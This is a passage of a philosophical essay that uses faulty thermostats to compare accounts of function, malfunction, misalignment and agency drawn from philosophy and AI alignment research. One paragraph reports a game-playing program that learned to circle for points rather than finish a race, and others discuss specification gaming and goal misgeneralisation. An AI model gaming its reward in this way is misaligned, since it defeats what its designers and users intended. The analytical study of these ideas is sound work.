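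Other philosophers have responded differently to the question of how broadly to describe a function. Carolyn Price argues that each trait has one correct function and offers principles for finding it. Berent Enç agrees that teleological theories of content need functions to be determinate, but raises problems for her principles. Nicholas Agar prefers to combine the candidates, so that a frog that snaps at passing insects represents small, dark, moving food. On this approach, the hallway system's function would be to heat the bedrooms to 20°C by holding the hallway at 20°C. The system fails at this because it holds the hallway at 20°C without heating the bedrooms to that temperature. Daniel Dennett thinks the indeterminacy does no harm in simple cases like the frog's, and Papineau says much the same about creatures without separate beliefs and desires. This is harder to accept for heating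 systems, because someone has to decide who pays to fix them.

Neander has also proposed a rule for deciding which cause, near or distant, a perceptual state represents. The state represents a cause that selection favoured the system for responding to. It does not represent a nearer cause, such as light reaching the eye, if responding to that was only a means of responding to the more distant one. This rule deals well with the objection that every thermostat really controls the bending of its own strip, because the maker wanted the strip to respond to its own warmth only as a means of responding to the air's temperature.

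The rule seems to cover the hallway but not the bedrooms. Neander holds that selection cannot favour a sensitivity that a system never had, and a hallway sensor hardly responds to bedrooms with their doors shut. But a designer, unlike natural selection, can choose a device for a sensitivity the designer wrongly believes it has, which may be what happened here.

### Levels of abstraction

An artefact can belong to several types and have several functions, so Floridi and colleagues always judge dysfunction relative to a chosen "level of abstraction", which identifies the type and function under consideration, rather than looking for one correct width. In their account, when all the tokens of a type fail to meet their specification, the specification requires a function F but the design is a blueprint for some other function, F*. In the hallway system, F is holding the bedrooms at 20°C and F*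 is holding the hallway at 20°C.

The chosen level affects both whether there is a fault and what kind it is. The system fails if its function is to heat the bedrooms. If its function is to hold the sensor at 20°C, it succeeds, and the cold bedrooms are an unwanted side effect. Because other heating systems avoid this effect, the system misfunctions in Floridi and colleagues' sense, like the oven that cooks well but scorches the floor.

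Moving the sensor to a bedroom would bring the bedrooms to 20°C and the hallway to nearly 27°C. Each arrangement avoids the other's unwanted effect, so if each were the standard for the other, both would count as misfunctioning. Floridi and colleagues discuss two types related in this way and conclude that neither can be the standard for the other. One has to compare both with a design meant to have neither effect, such as a system with a separate valve and sensor in every room.

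The method makes hidden disagreements visible. If the manufacturer says that the thermostat works and the family says that it does not, they may be judging it at different levels, and both may be right. That leaves open whether anyone owes the family a repair. Floridi and colleagues trace malfunction in human-made artefacts to gaps between the function the designer intended and the purpose the user experiences, but they do not say which should prevail when the two differ.

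### Functions and plans for use

Vermaas and Houkes (2003), in *Developing Plans of Use*, start from what users do. A use plan is a series of actions that someone considers as a means to a goal, and at least one of the actions involves handling an artefact. The plan for drying hair with a blow-dryer, for example, is to plug it in, switch it on, move the warm air over the hair, then switch it off and put it away. Designers develop such plans and communicate them to users, and they also describe new artefacts when the plans need them.

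On this account, an artefact's function is a physical or chemical capacity that people believe it has and believe will help the plan for using it reach its goal. The definition is meant to exclude side effects and private ambitions. A saw spreads sawdust, but plans for using saws do not normally aim to produce it. The designer of a laser-guided saw may hope to prove her skill and win her company market share, but users do not saw wood for either purpose.

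For the thermostat, the plan is roughly to mount the unit in a typical room, set the dial and leave the heating on, with comfort as the goal. The thermostat's function is the capacity that is supposed to serve this goal, which is to switch the heater according to the surrounding air temperature. Vermaas and Houkes can therefore use both a narrow description and a wide one. The hallway thermostat performs its function, but the plan it belongs to fails. Of the three proposals, this one fits the case best.

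A weakness of this account is that it makes functions depend on beliefs, which may be foolish. Vermaas and Houkes suggest that one could require the beliefs to have valid grounds. Suppose the designer compared the hallway with the bedrooms in October, when the doors were open, and found them equally warm. This would give some support to the belief that controlling the hallway's temperature would warm the bedrooms. If the designer never checked, then under the stricter definition, holding the hallway at 20°C was never the system's function.

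On this account, designers and users may also have different standards from the start. The user has a goal, g. The designer adopts g′, the closest approximation to g that seems consistent and achievable, and later compares what users actually bring about, g″, with g′. The user compares g″ with g. If the family wants everyone to be comfortable all the time, the designer may settle for 20°C in every bedroom. A system that achieved this would satisfy the designer, but a grandmother who still felt cold would have just as much reason to complain.

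Vermaas and Houkes distinguish proper use, which follows the designer's plan, from rational use, which meets ordinary standards of practical reasoning, such as choosing means that one believes suit the goal. Soothing a baby with the hum of a blow-dryer is rational but improper, and so is turning the drifted thermostat down to 17°C to get 20°C. Leaving the dial at 20°C in the hallway house is proper, but it is a rational way to heat the bedrooms only until the family learns that they stay at 15°C.

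They define designing so broadly that anyone who develops a use plan and communicates it to others is a designer. An owner who sticks a note saying "set to 17 for 20" beside the drifted thermostat's dial has therefore redesigned its use. Guests who follow the note get the temperature they expect, so the thermostat works correctly under the owner's plan even though it is 3°C out under the manufacturer's.

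### Designer, installer and user

A heating system involves more people than its designer and user. In *Technical Artefacts and Agentive Roles*, Houkes and Vermaas distinguish users, makers, product designers and manufacturers, and a heating system usually has an installer as well.

Suppose the designer's drawing shows the sensor in the main bedroom, but the installer mounts it in the hallway, where there is already a cable. The manufacturer says the unit works, because it controls the air around it. The designer says the house does not match the drawing. The installer turned the dial up, heard the boiler light and considers the job done. The tenants are cold in bed, but their landlord, who pays for the fuel, is satisfied with bedrooms at 15°C. They could all have their facts right and still disagree about whether the device is working.

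Economists study arrangements of this kind as principal-agent problems, in which one party (the principal) appoints another (the agent) to act on its behalf. LaCroix (2022), in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, argues that the alignment problem in AI has the same structure and comes mainly from unequal information, not conflicting aims. The installer may know that hallways run warm when the owner does not, or may take a short cut that the owner cannot see. Even parties who share an aim can fail, as in LaCroix's example of a game that both players win if one guesses the number the other has chosen. Similarly, an installer who sincerely wants warm bedrooms may not know that the family closes its doors at night.

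Only some of these disputes are about facts. *Theories of Technical Functions* (Kroes, 2010) discusses Sven Ove Hansson's distinction between describing a function and assigning one. A violinist who tells a friend that the object in the violin case is a shoulder rest describes its function, and the description may be false. A violinist who decides to use a cushion as a shoulder rest assigns it a function. The assignment may succeed or fail, but it is neither true nor false.

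If the tenants say that the system is for heating the bedrooms, they may be describing what the designer intended, which can be checked against the drawing. Or they may be announcing what they will use it for. In that case the drawing doesn't prove them wrong, and the system can have one function for them and another for the landlord. Kroes's general scheme allows for this, because an object can have a function relative to a use plan, a group of people or a larger system that contains it.

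There should be some limit to the functions people can assign to a device. Kroes discusses Peter McLaughlin's theory that an agent's mental states give an object its function, whatever the object can physically do. On this theory, if a tenant decided that the thermostat was for keeping the garden warm, it would count as failing at its function even if it were sound. Kroes thinks that functions depend on both human intentions and physical structure. His view rules out warming the garden as a function, but probably not warming the bedrooms, which a heating system can do.

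The designer's plan probably does not lose its authority merely because nobody remembers it. Few tenants read the manual or know who planned the heating. Houkes (2008), in *Designing is the Construction of Use Plans*, argues that the plan-based account can accommodate unread manuals and unknown designers. But the tenants have neither seen the plan nor agreed to it, so citing it is a poor answer to their complaints about cold bedrooms.

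Designers and landlords can try to prevent the conflict. Vermaas and Houkes point out that the words "push" and "pull" help people who want to use a door correctly, while a mechanical closer stops people who want to leave it open. Similarly, clear numbers on a dial help a tenant who wants to follow the plan, but a landlord who wants no room above 21°C would do better to fit a stop that keeps the dial from turning past that setting. The stop makes tenants comply with the landlord's aim, but it doesn't show that this aim is the right standard for the thermostat.

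### Definitions of misalignment in AI research

Definitions of misalignment in AI research also differ over whose aim counts and how broadly to describe it. They concern systems that learn or optimise, so applying them to thermostats tests their wording and does not show what the researchers think about thermostats.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives an early definition with a very wide standard. It counts an AI as misaligned whenever the AI chooses its behaviour by a reward function (a rule that scores its actions) that differs from the "true welfare of relevant humans", who include the designer, the user and others whom the system affects. In the paper's example, OpenAI rewarded a program for points in a boat-racing game, and the program learned to circle round the targets that earned points instead of finishing the race.

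A thermostat has no reward function, but its set point is the closest equivalent. By that standard, the hallway thermostat is misaligned, because its set point applies to the hallway while the family's welfare depends on the bedrooms. The drifted thermostat is harder to classify. If its standard is the specified 20°C, which suits the family, the only fault is the sensor's inaccurate reading. If its standard is whatever temperature its sensor reads as 20°C, it is misaligned, because it in effect maintains a true 23°C.

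Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield reject the idea that misalignment is merely an error in design. They compare a reward function to a contract, which can never cover every circumstance. A contract to deliver peas, for example, may not provide for a hurricane that destroys the crop. Reward functions go wrong because designers can't think of everything, better ones cost too much, or nobody knows how to build them. Any of these could explain the hallway sensor. The designer may not have thought about closed doors, may have wanted to save the price of a cable, or may have wanted to measure comfort itself and not known how. A designer who knowingly saved the price of the cable made a compromise rather than a mistake, so "design fault" may be the wrong name for the result.

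A standard based on everyone's welfare also leaves a problem when people disagree. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield accept that some misalignment with somebody's values is then inevitable. If one partner prefers 18°C and the other 22°C, a perfect thermostat at 20°C is two degrees off for each of them. The drifted one, at 23°C, is five degrees off for the first partner and one degree off for the second. *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (2024) observes that most earlier work treated misalignment as a global property of a system, often a yes-or-no one, without measuring how far a system is aligned with one group compared with another. A yes-or-no answer would not show this couple how far the thermostat is from what each of them prefers.

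Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) uses the developer's intent as the standard instead. It defines misalignment as an AI system knowingly causing harm that its developers did not intend. The paper uses "knowingly" very broadly, requiring only that the harm have an intrinsic reason, meaning a factor that the system could in principle predict and that is therefore present in the system or its training process. The system need not be able to put the factor into words. Researchers might detect it by training a probe, a small program that reads the system's internal states.

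Harm is a mistake if the reason for it lies only in the AI's surroundings. One example is an AI that jokes about death to a user without knowing that the user is at a funeral. Another is an AI that runs a power grid and overloads a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance.

By this test the hallway thermostat seems to make a mistake, because it contains no information about the bedrooms and so resembles the AI at the funeral. One could reply that the thermostat's design corresponds to an AI's training. Shah and colleagues count incorrect inputs to training, such as a badly chosen reward, as intrinsic reasons, and the decision to measure the hallway looks like an incorrect input. Whether the thermostat makes a mistake then depends on how far one takes the comparison between designing a thermostat and training a model.

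The drifted thermostat's fault is inside it, but the reason for its error is not intrinsic, because its one sensor gives no way to predict that the readings are 3°C low. A thermostat whose program subtracts 3°C does contain the reason for its error, since an engineer could find the subtraction in the program. So does a thermostat that has a second, accurate sensor but does not use it. All three devices hold the room at 23°C, so under this definition misalignment depends on what information a device contains as well as what it does.

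The definition applies more naturally to the heating controller that learned from the family's complaints in October. If it learned to keep the hallway warm, it learned an unintended goal that fitted its training and failed in new conditions. Shah and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation and list it as one of two sources of misalignment. The other is specification gaming, in which the specification rewards the wrong thing. The controller also receives readings of 15°C from sensors in the bedrooms every December night, but they do not affect what it does.

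The paper is concerned with harm severe enough to affect humanity, so a cold bedroom may not count. It groups risks by the measures that would reduce them, and Shah and colleagues say that the categories overlap and are not exhaustive. They separate mistakes from misalignment because testing and other ordinary safety engineering work well when the system is not acting as an adversary. A thermostat is never an adversary in that sense, so these methods should work well for it.

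The choice between welfare and the developer's intent matters most when the developer does not want what is good for the user. Suppose the landlord orders the hallway sensor to keep the bedrooms cool and the fuel bills low. The system is misaligned under Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's definition, because the tenants are among the relevant humans, but not under the DeepMind definition, because it does what its designers intended.

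Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, separates two uses of "misalignment". In one, a system's behaviour or objectives deviate from a specified target. In the other, the system leads to bad outcomes. Großmann warns against inferring misalignment from outcomes alone, because an aligned system can do harm by accident and a misaligned one may do none. Intentions are also easy to reconstruct afterwards, so almost any harm can be called "unintended". Großmann draws a comparison with negligence law, which judges an action by what people could have known at the time, and recommends fixing the target in advance.

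Someone sets a thermostat's target in advance on its dial. The drifted thermostat misses that target from the first night, even if the people in the house don't mind, as with the couple who like 23°C. A working thermostat that keeps a room at 20°C as requested may dry out the air and crack an antique violin, but the crack does not show that the thermostat was misaligned.

Whether the hallway system deviates from its target depends on what somebody specified before the winter. It does if the contract promised 20°C in the bedrooms, but not if the contract promised 20°C at the thermostat. In the second case, Großmann would distrust the family's later statement that they obviously wanted warm bedrooms as a reconstruction. This seems too strict, because most people who buy heating want warm bedrooms and never think to write it down. One can therefore often establish an unstated intention without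 relying on how things turned out.

Großmann's notion of deviation also fails to separate misalignment from breakdown. The stuck thermostat misses the 20°C target by 10°C, more than the drifted thermostat does. If any departure in behaviour counts as misalignment, the stuck thermostat is the most misaligned of the three. Counting only departures in objectives avoids this result, but then one has to say whether a thermostat has an objective.

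Even a specified target can be of several kinds. Großmann cites the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who distinguishes between aligning an AI with people's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. For a thermostat, the instruction might be the number on the dial and the intention to have warm bedrooms. One occupant might prefer 22°C, a cooler room might be in the baby's interest, and the family might value burning less gas. The hallway system follows the instruction but defeats the intention because it keeps the bedrooms cool, which may even serve the baby's interest and the family's values.

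A textbook from the AI safety centre CeSIA reproduces the AI researcher Paul Christiano's definition of alignment as the problem of building machines that "faithfully try to do what we want them to do". The definition also offers an alternative standard, what people ought to want. If a thermostat can try at all, the drifted one is trying to reach 20°C but has bad information, which suggests incompetence rather than misalignment. The hallway thermostat is trying to do something else, or trying to do the right thing in the wrong place, depending again on how broadly we describe its aim.

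LaCroix's remarks come closest to allowing that simple devices can be misaligned. Philosophers usually define an agent as something that acts intentionally, and LaCroix writes that even a more inclusive notion of agency is unnecessary for value-alignment problems to arise. This removes one reason for excluding thermostats, but LaCroix does not claim that they can be misaligned. LaCroix is discussing AI systems with objective functions, and describes intelligence as an ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, whereas a thermostat has at most one goal and a closed door can easily prevent it from achieving that goal.

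The forum comment *Is every undesired behavior an AI system exhibits “misalignment”, regardless of the cause?* imagines a navigation app that steers drivers away from seven collisions on an icy road near a ski resort. The app limits diversions onto a county road to the road's capacity of 400 vehicles an hour, but it applies the limit to each collision separately, so it sends up to 2,800 an hour. The county road has no phone reception, so the app does not detect the resulting 14-mile jam and keeps sending cars into it. Hundreds of people spend the night in the snow.

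The comment does not answer its question, and the definitions above give different answers. The drivers' welfare clearly suffered, and the developers intended the app to respect the road's capacity, but it did not. Under the DeepMind test, the jam, like the temperature of the bedrooms, was something the device could not detect. But the app issued every diversion and could have counted them.

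## Tests that separate a failed part from a wrong target

People who agree about what a heating system is for can still disagree about whether misalignment and malfunction are the same thing. If they are, no experiment on a device should be able to tell them apart. Two simple experiments can test this.

In the repair test, a technician restores every part to its design specification and checks whether the trouble stops. In the disturbance test, an experimenter changes the conditions around the device and checks whether it still holds a variable steady that nobody intended it to control, or holds the intended variable at an unintended value.

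### Three thermostats in three kinds of weather

Suppose an experimenter leaves all three dials at 20°C and lets the temperatures settle with the outdoors at −5, 0 and 10°C. The heater at full power still warms a room 30°C above the outdoors, and the bedrooms in the hallway house keep three quarters of the hallway's excess over the outdoors. Ignoring the small swing of the switching cycle, the results are:

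| | −5°C outdoors | 0°C outdoors | 10°C outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck thermostat's room | 25°C | 30°C | 40°C |
| Drifted thermostat's room | 23°C | 23°C | 23°C |
| Hallway | 20°C | 20°C | 20°C |
| Bedrooms off the hallway | 13.75°C | 15°C | 17.5°C |

The drifted thermostat holds its room at 23°C, while the stuck one does not regulate its room's temperature. A single reading could fail to tell them apart, because when it is −7°C outside, the stuck thermostat's room would also settle at 23°C.

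The system regulates the hallway and warms the bedrooms as a by-product. Temperature measurements alone might suggest that it regulates the bedrooms poorly, since they warm by only 3.75°C while the outdoors warms by 15°C. Disturbing one variable and leaving the other alone shows which one the system regulates. Opening a bedroom window behind a closed door hardly affects the heater, but opening the front door makes it run for longer.

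The test is slow because the stuck thermostat's room, with a time constant of five hours, needs about 15 hours to complete 95 per cent of a change. The weather must also stay within the range the heater can handle. Below about −7°C, the drifted thermostat's heater runs continuously and its room cools with the weather. At −10°C, full power gives exactly 20°C, so the stuck thermostat, the drifted one and a sound one would all seem to be working properly.

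To test a governor, the experimenter changes the engine's load. With the worn and overtuned governors, the engine's speed swings around the intended value, whereas the Jenkin governor with the worn rubbing surface holds the engine at a wrong speed.

### Crossing the two tests

New parts fix the stuck thermostat, the worn governor and the drifted thermostat. But if every part were replaced with a perfect copy, the hallway system would still leave the bedrooms cold, and the overtuned governor would still hunt.

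| | Repair cures it | Repair does not cure it |
|---|---|---|
| Holds an unintended value or variable | Drifted thermostat | Hallway thermostat |
| Holds no unintended value or variable | Stuck thermostat, worn governor | Overtuned governor |

Every cell of the table has a device in it, so the result of one test does not predict the result of the other. The thermostat with an altered bit in its memory belongs in the same cell as the drifted one, because it holds 22°C until someone restores the stored number. The thermostat whose program subtracts 3°C belongs in the same cell as the hallway thermostat, because every part of it is already as the programmer specified.

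Five hand-picked devices can't show how common each combination is, but they do show that all four are possible. A regulator that holds a wrong value may therefore have worn parts or sound ones.

Someone who thinks misalignment is a kind of malfunction can accept all this, but would still need the disturbance test to tell it apart from other kinds.

### The drawing and the aim

The repair test restores a device to its drawing, so the choice of drawing can change the result. If the designer's drawing shows the sensor in the main bedroom and the installer put it in the hallway, the repair is to move the sensor, which fixes the cold bedrooms. If the drawing accepts any sensor that reads within 4°C of the true temperature, the drifted sensor already complies and the technician has no reason to replace it. Repair can also make a device behave worse. The overtuned governor that a workshop happened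 to fill with thick oil runs steadily until someone replaces that oil with the kind the drawing specifies.

Some devices have no suitable drawing. For example, nobody specified the threshold that the learning controller learned in October. A technician could restore the controller to its factory state and let it learn again, but that would be a new experiment rather than a repair, because the controller might learn something different.

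Both tests also require a known aim, because "trouble" and "unintended" have no meaning without one. Someone who didn't know the aim could fill in the whole table of temperatures but couldn't say which rows were failures.

Someone who doesn't know a device's aim might be able to infer it from a drawing. *Topological inference of teleology* (Everett, 1999) describes a program called CARNOT that does something similar for engines, refrigerators and other machines that work by heating and cooling a fluid. It correctly inferred the functions of the parts in 49 designs. The task is hard because identical parts can do different jobs. In one air-conditioning system, one heater makes a jet of steam while an identical heater absorbs warmth from the space that people want to cool. If each part could play three roles, a system of 20 parts would have about 3.5 billion possible interpretations.

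CARNOT chooses among them by weighing evidence from how the parts connect, using a list of roles that its programmers supplied. It therefore relies on knowledge of what such machines are usually for, and Everett says it cannot recognise novel uses. He also observes that a designer's intentions belong to the social world rather than the physical one. Someone who knows what heating is usually for could reasonably guess from a plan of the hallway house that the family wants warm bedrooms, but the guess would rest on knowledge of families as well as the plan.

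### Diagnosis from known purposes

In *Representation and Use of Teleological Knowledge in the Multi-Modeling Approach*, Brajnik, Chittaro and colleagues describe DYNAMIS, a program that diagnoses faults in a home heating system with a thermostat. DYNAMIS contains a model of the designer's goals, such as keeping the room within half a degree of 18°C. The model also includes the conditions for achieving each goal, including the right settings and a suitable environment.

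DYNAMIS first checks for user error, because people often call a technician when they have merely used a device wrongly. It compares the user's goals and settings with those in its model. If the settings are right but the temperature is wrong, it classes the goal as unachieved, breaks it into subgoals, and looks for the physical processes that have failed. It searches for a faulty component last.

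This is close to a repair test carried out by reasoning. Given a goal of 20°C, DYNAMIS would class both the stuck and the drifted thermostat as failing to achieve it, and would look for a bad part in each. It could do this without detecting that the drifted one holds a steady temperature. If an owner got 20°C by turning the drifted thermostat's dial down to 17°C, DYNAMIS would probably classify that as misuse. After correcting the dial to 20°C, it would find the room at 23°C and begin looking for the bad sensor.

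The hallway system is harder for DYNAMIS to diagnose. If the model's goal concerns the bedrooms, DYNAMIS will search for a failed component that does not exist. If the goal concerns the hallway, the system has achieved it, and the cold bedrooms are an undesired behaviour that corresponds to no goal in the model. Brajnik and colleagues say that searching for unachieved goals is useless in such cases, and they advise using knowledge of the system's structure and behaviour to look for unforeseen effects instead.

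DYNAMIS cannot be used to discover that a device has a purpose, because the designer's goals are part of the program's input. A model of a tap or a battery can include a goal, just as a model of a thermostat can.

### Goals inferred from behaviour

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) infer goals from behaviour alone. They build on Dennett's idea that people predict some systems from physical laws and others by treating them as rational, with beliefs and desires. They call a system a "device" when an observer describes it by a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an "agent" when an observer describes it by what it is trying to achieve.

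Let D be the probability that the device descriptions, averaged together, give to the observed behaviour, and let A be the same for the agent descriptions. If both kinds of description start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

probability that the system is an agent = A/(A + D)

One test compared two explanations for how a triangle moved around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. If the triangle was a device, it chose each move based on its last move and whatever was directly in front of it. If it was an agent, it headed for one of the balloons, with occasional mistakes. The odds favoured an agent by more than 900 to one when the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, and a device by hundreds of millions to one when it ran in circles. They still strongly favoured an agent when the triangle took a clumsy route to the blue balloon, using 66 steps instead of 36.

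Orseau and colleagues did not apply the calculation to a thermostat, but they consider it a borderline case because "heat if the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple descriptions.

Watching the thermostat for longer would not help much. If both descriptions predict the same switching, each new observation multiplies A and D by the same amount, so the odds stay where the observer's initial weights put them. In the general version of the method, each extra bit in a description halves its weight. If the goal took three more bits to state than the rule, the odds would stay at eight to one against an agent.

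The stuck thermostat has much the same problem, since "always heat" and "make the room as hot as possible" are both short and both fit its behavior perfectly. The method can therefore distinguish the stuck thermostat's apparent goal from the drifted one's, but it gives no strong reason to deny that the stuck thermostat has a goal. It also leaves out the system's design, so it cannot detect a departure from that design.

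### A heater that cools

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object in *Discovering Agents* that this method considers only what a system actually does. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe is ideal for stopping the water, but only by accident, and the same is true of a stuck thermostat that gives 20°C on a −10°C night. They add that if a system has very few possible behaviours, its description is already too short for a goal to shorten it. This probably applies to a switch that is only ever on or off.

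"Discovering Agents" defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy, the rule by which they choose actions, if their actions affected the world differently. In one example, a mouse on ice can go left or right. It slips the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right nine times out of ten. If an experimenter moves most of the cheese to the left and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it will start going left. A rock in a pipe is not an agent by this definition, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

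The experimenter alters a thermostat's heater so that it cools the room. An existing thermostat will not adapt and will keep switching the heater on because the room is too cold, which makes the room colder. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that a thermostat is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the altered heater, they would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent.

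Making the heater cool the room is a much stricter test than changing the weather. A working thermostat can handle a cold night with its existing rule, but it would need a new rule to handle a heater that cools. The learning controller passes the stricter test while it is learning and fails once the installer switches the learning off. Kenton and colleagues make the same distinction for AI systems trained by trial and error, counting the training process as an agent but generally not the finished policy.

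They also give a procedure for finding out what an agent wants for its own sake. The experimenter cuts the effects of one variable on everything downstream and checks whether the agent still adapts to changes in that variable. If the designer of the hallway system learned that the hallway's temperature would have no effect on the bedrooms, the designer would presumably stop caring about the hallway, which would show that it mattered only as a means. So keeping the hallway at 20°C is not a goal in itself, either for the thermostat alone, which has no goal, or for the thermostat with its designer, whose goal is warm bedrooms.

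That result is closer to the engineer's view that the designer had the right aim and made a mistake than to the view that the device has a wrong goal. It also depends on idealised assumptions. Kenton and colleagues guarantee a correct answer only if agents respond in the best possible way to every change, and real designers overlook things such as doors. The result also depends on which variables the model includes. If a model leaves out what an agent really wants, the procedure labels the nearest causes of it as the goal, so an analyst who left out the bedrooms could conclude that the goal was a warm hallway.

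### Degrees of goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) replace the yes-or-no answer with a scale in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. They point out that one can draw the same causal model with or without separate variables for the rules behind it, and that the 2022 algorithm finds an agent in only one of the two drawings. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, depends on how much better one can predict a system's choices by supposing that it pursues a given goal, however well or badly, than by guessing at random.

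For a single choice between two options with equal stakes, the measure reduces to

ln 2 + c ln c + (1 − c) ln(1 − c)

where c is the share of choices that serve the goal. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does scores 0.69, the maximum.

It is easy to apply this to thermostats. Suppose an experimenter brings a room to temperatures spread evenly between 15 and 25°C and records whether the heater is on. A choice serves the goal if it moves the room towards the target. Ignoring the switching gap, the scores are:

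| Thermostat | Goal of 20°C | Goal of 23°C | Goal of maximum heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Drifted | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| Stuck | 0 | 0.19 | 0.69 |

The measure identifies 23°C as the drifted thermostat's target, as the disturbance test does. But it gives the stuck thermostat a perfect score for pursuing heat. It would also give a thermostat with reversed wires, which always does the wrong thing, a score of 0.69 for the 20°C goal, because consistently avoiding a goal is as predictable as consistently pursuing it. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could fix this by making scores for avoiding a goal negative.

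The scores also depend on the range of conditions tested. If the experimenter tried only temperatures below 20°C, all three thermostats would keep the heater on and have identical scores. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the measure can change with the conditions, and suggest interventions might separate true goals from ones that happen to fit.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, instead use the ratio of a policy's probabilities under two ways of generating policies, one more goal-directed than the other. The less goal-directed way could be choosing a policy completely at random. A rule that always heats might again score well, since it is the best policy for anyone who wants heat.

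One way to exclude the stuck thermostat is to check that influence runs in both directions. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) treats an agent and its environment as two interacting systems and uses randomised interventions to measure the effect of each on the other. Both thermostats' heaters warm the air, but warming the air makes only the drifted thermostat turn its heater off. The framework also considers how persistent, selective and organised the interaction is, since it does not treat two-way influence as enough for agency.

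Other recent accounts also deny that working thermostats are agents. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that behaviour alone cannot establish agency, and that a thermostat merely reacts because nothing inside it evaluates alternatives. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) treats the set point as a minimal mandate but classes the thermostat as a "delegated system" rather than an agent. The thermostat compares the temperature with the set point but doesn't assess whether the difference matters, and it cannot revise what it does. These are reasonable requirements for agency, but a thermostat can hold a room at 23°C without meeting any of them.

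*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that agency depends on choices an observer makes beforehand, including where to draw the system's boundary and what counts as a meaningful goal. This casts doubt on whether there is a fact about agency for such methods to find. Even a broken thermostat that always produces 20°C can seem to have 20°C as its goal. The dependence on an observer's choices is a good reason to state the boundary and the variables before running a test. It doesn't make the result arbitrary, because the room with the drifted thermostat stays at 23°C whether or not anyone considers the thermostat an agent.

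*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) raises the harder problem of how finely to describe a goal. A tennis player who wants to win and one who wants to win by a certain margin may play alike for most of a match. A heating system that controls the hallway temperature and one that controls the bedroom temperature may behave alike while the bedroom doors are open. Closing the doors distinguishes the two, but there are always other conditions that nobody has tried.
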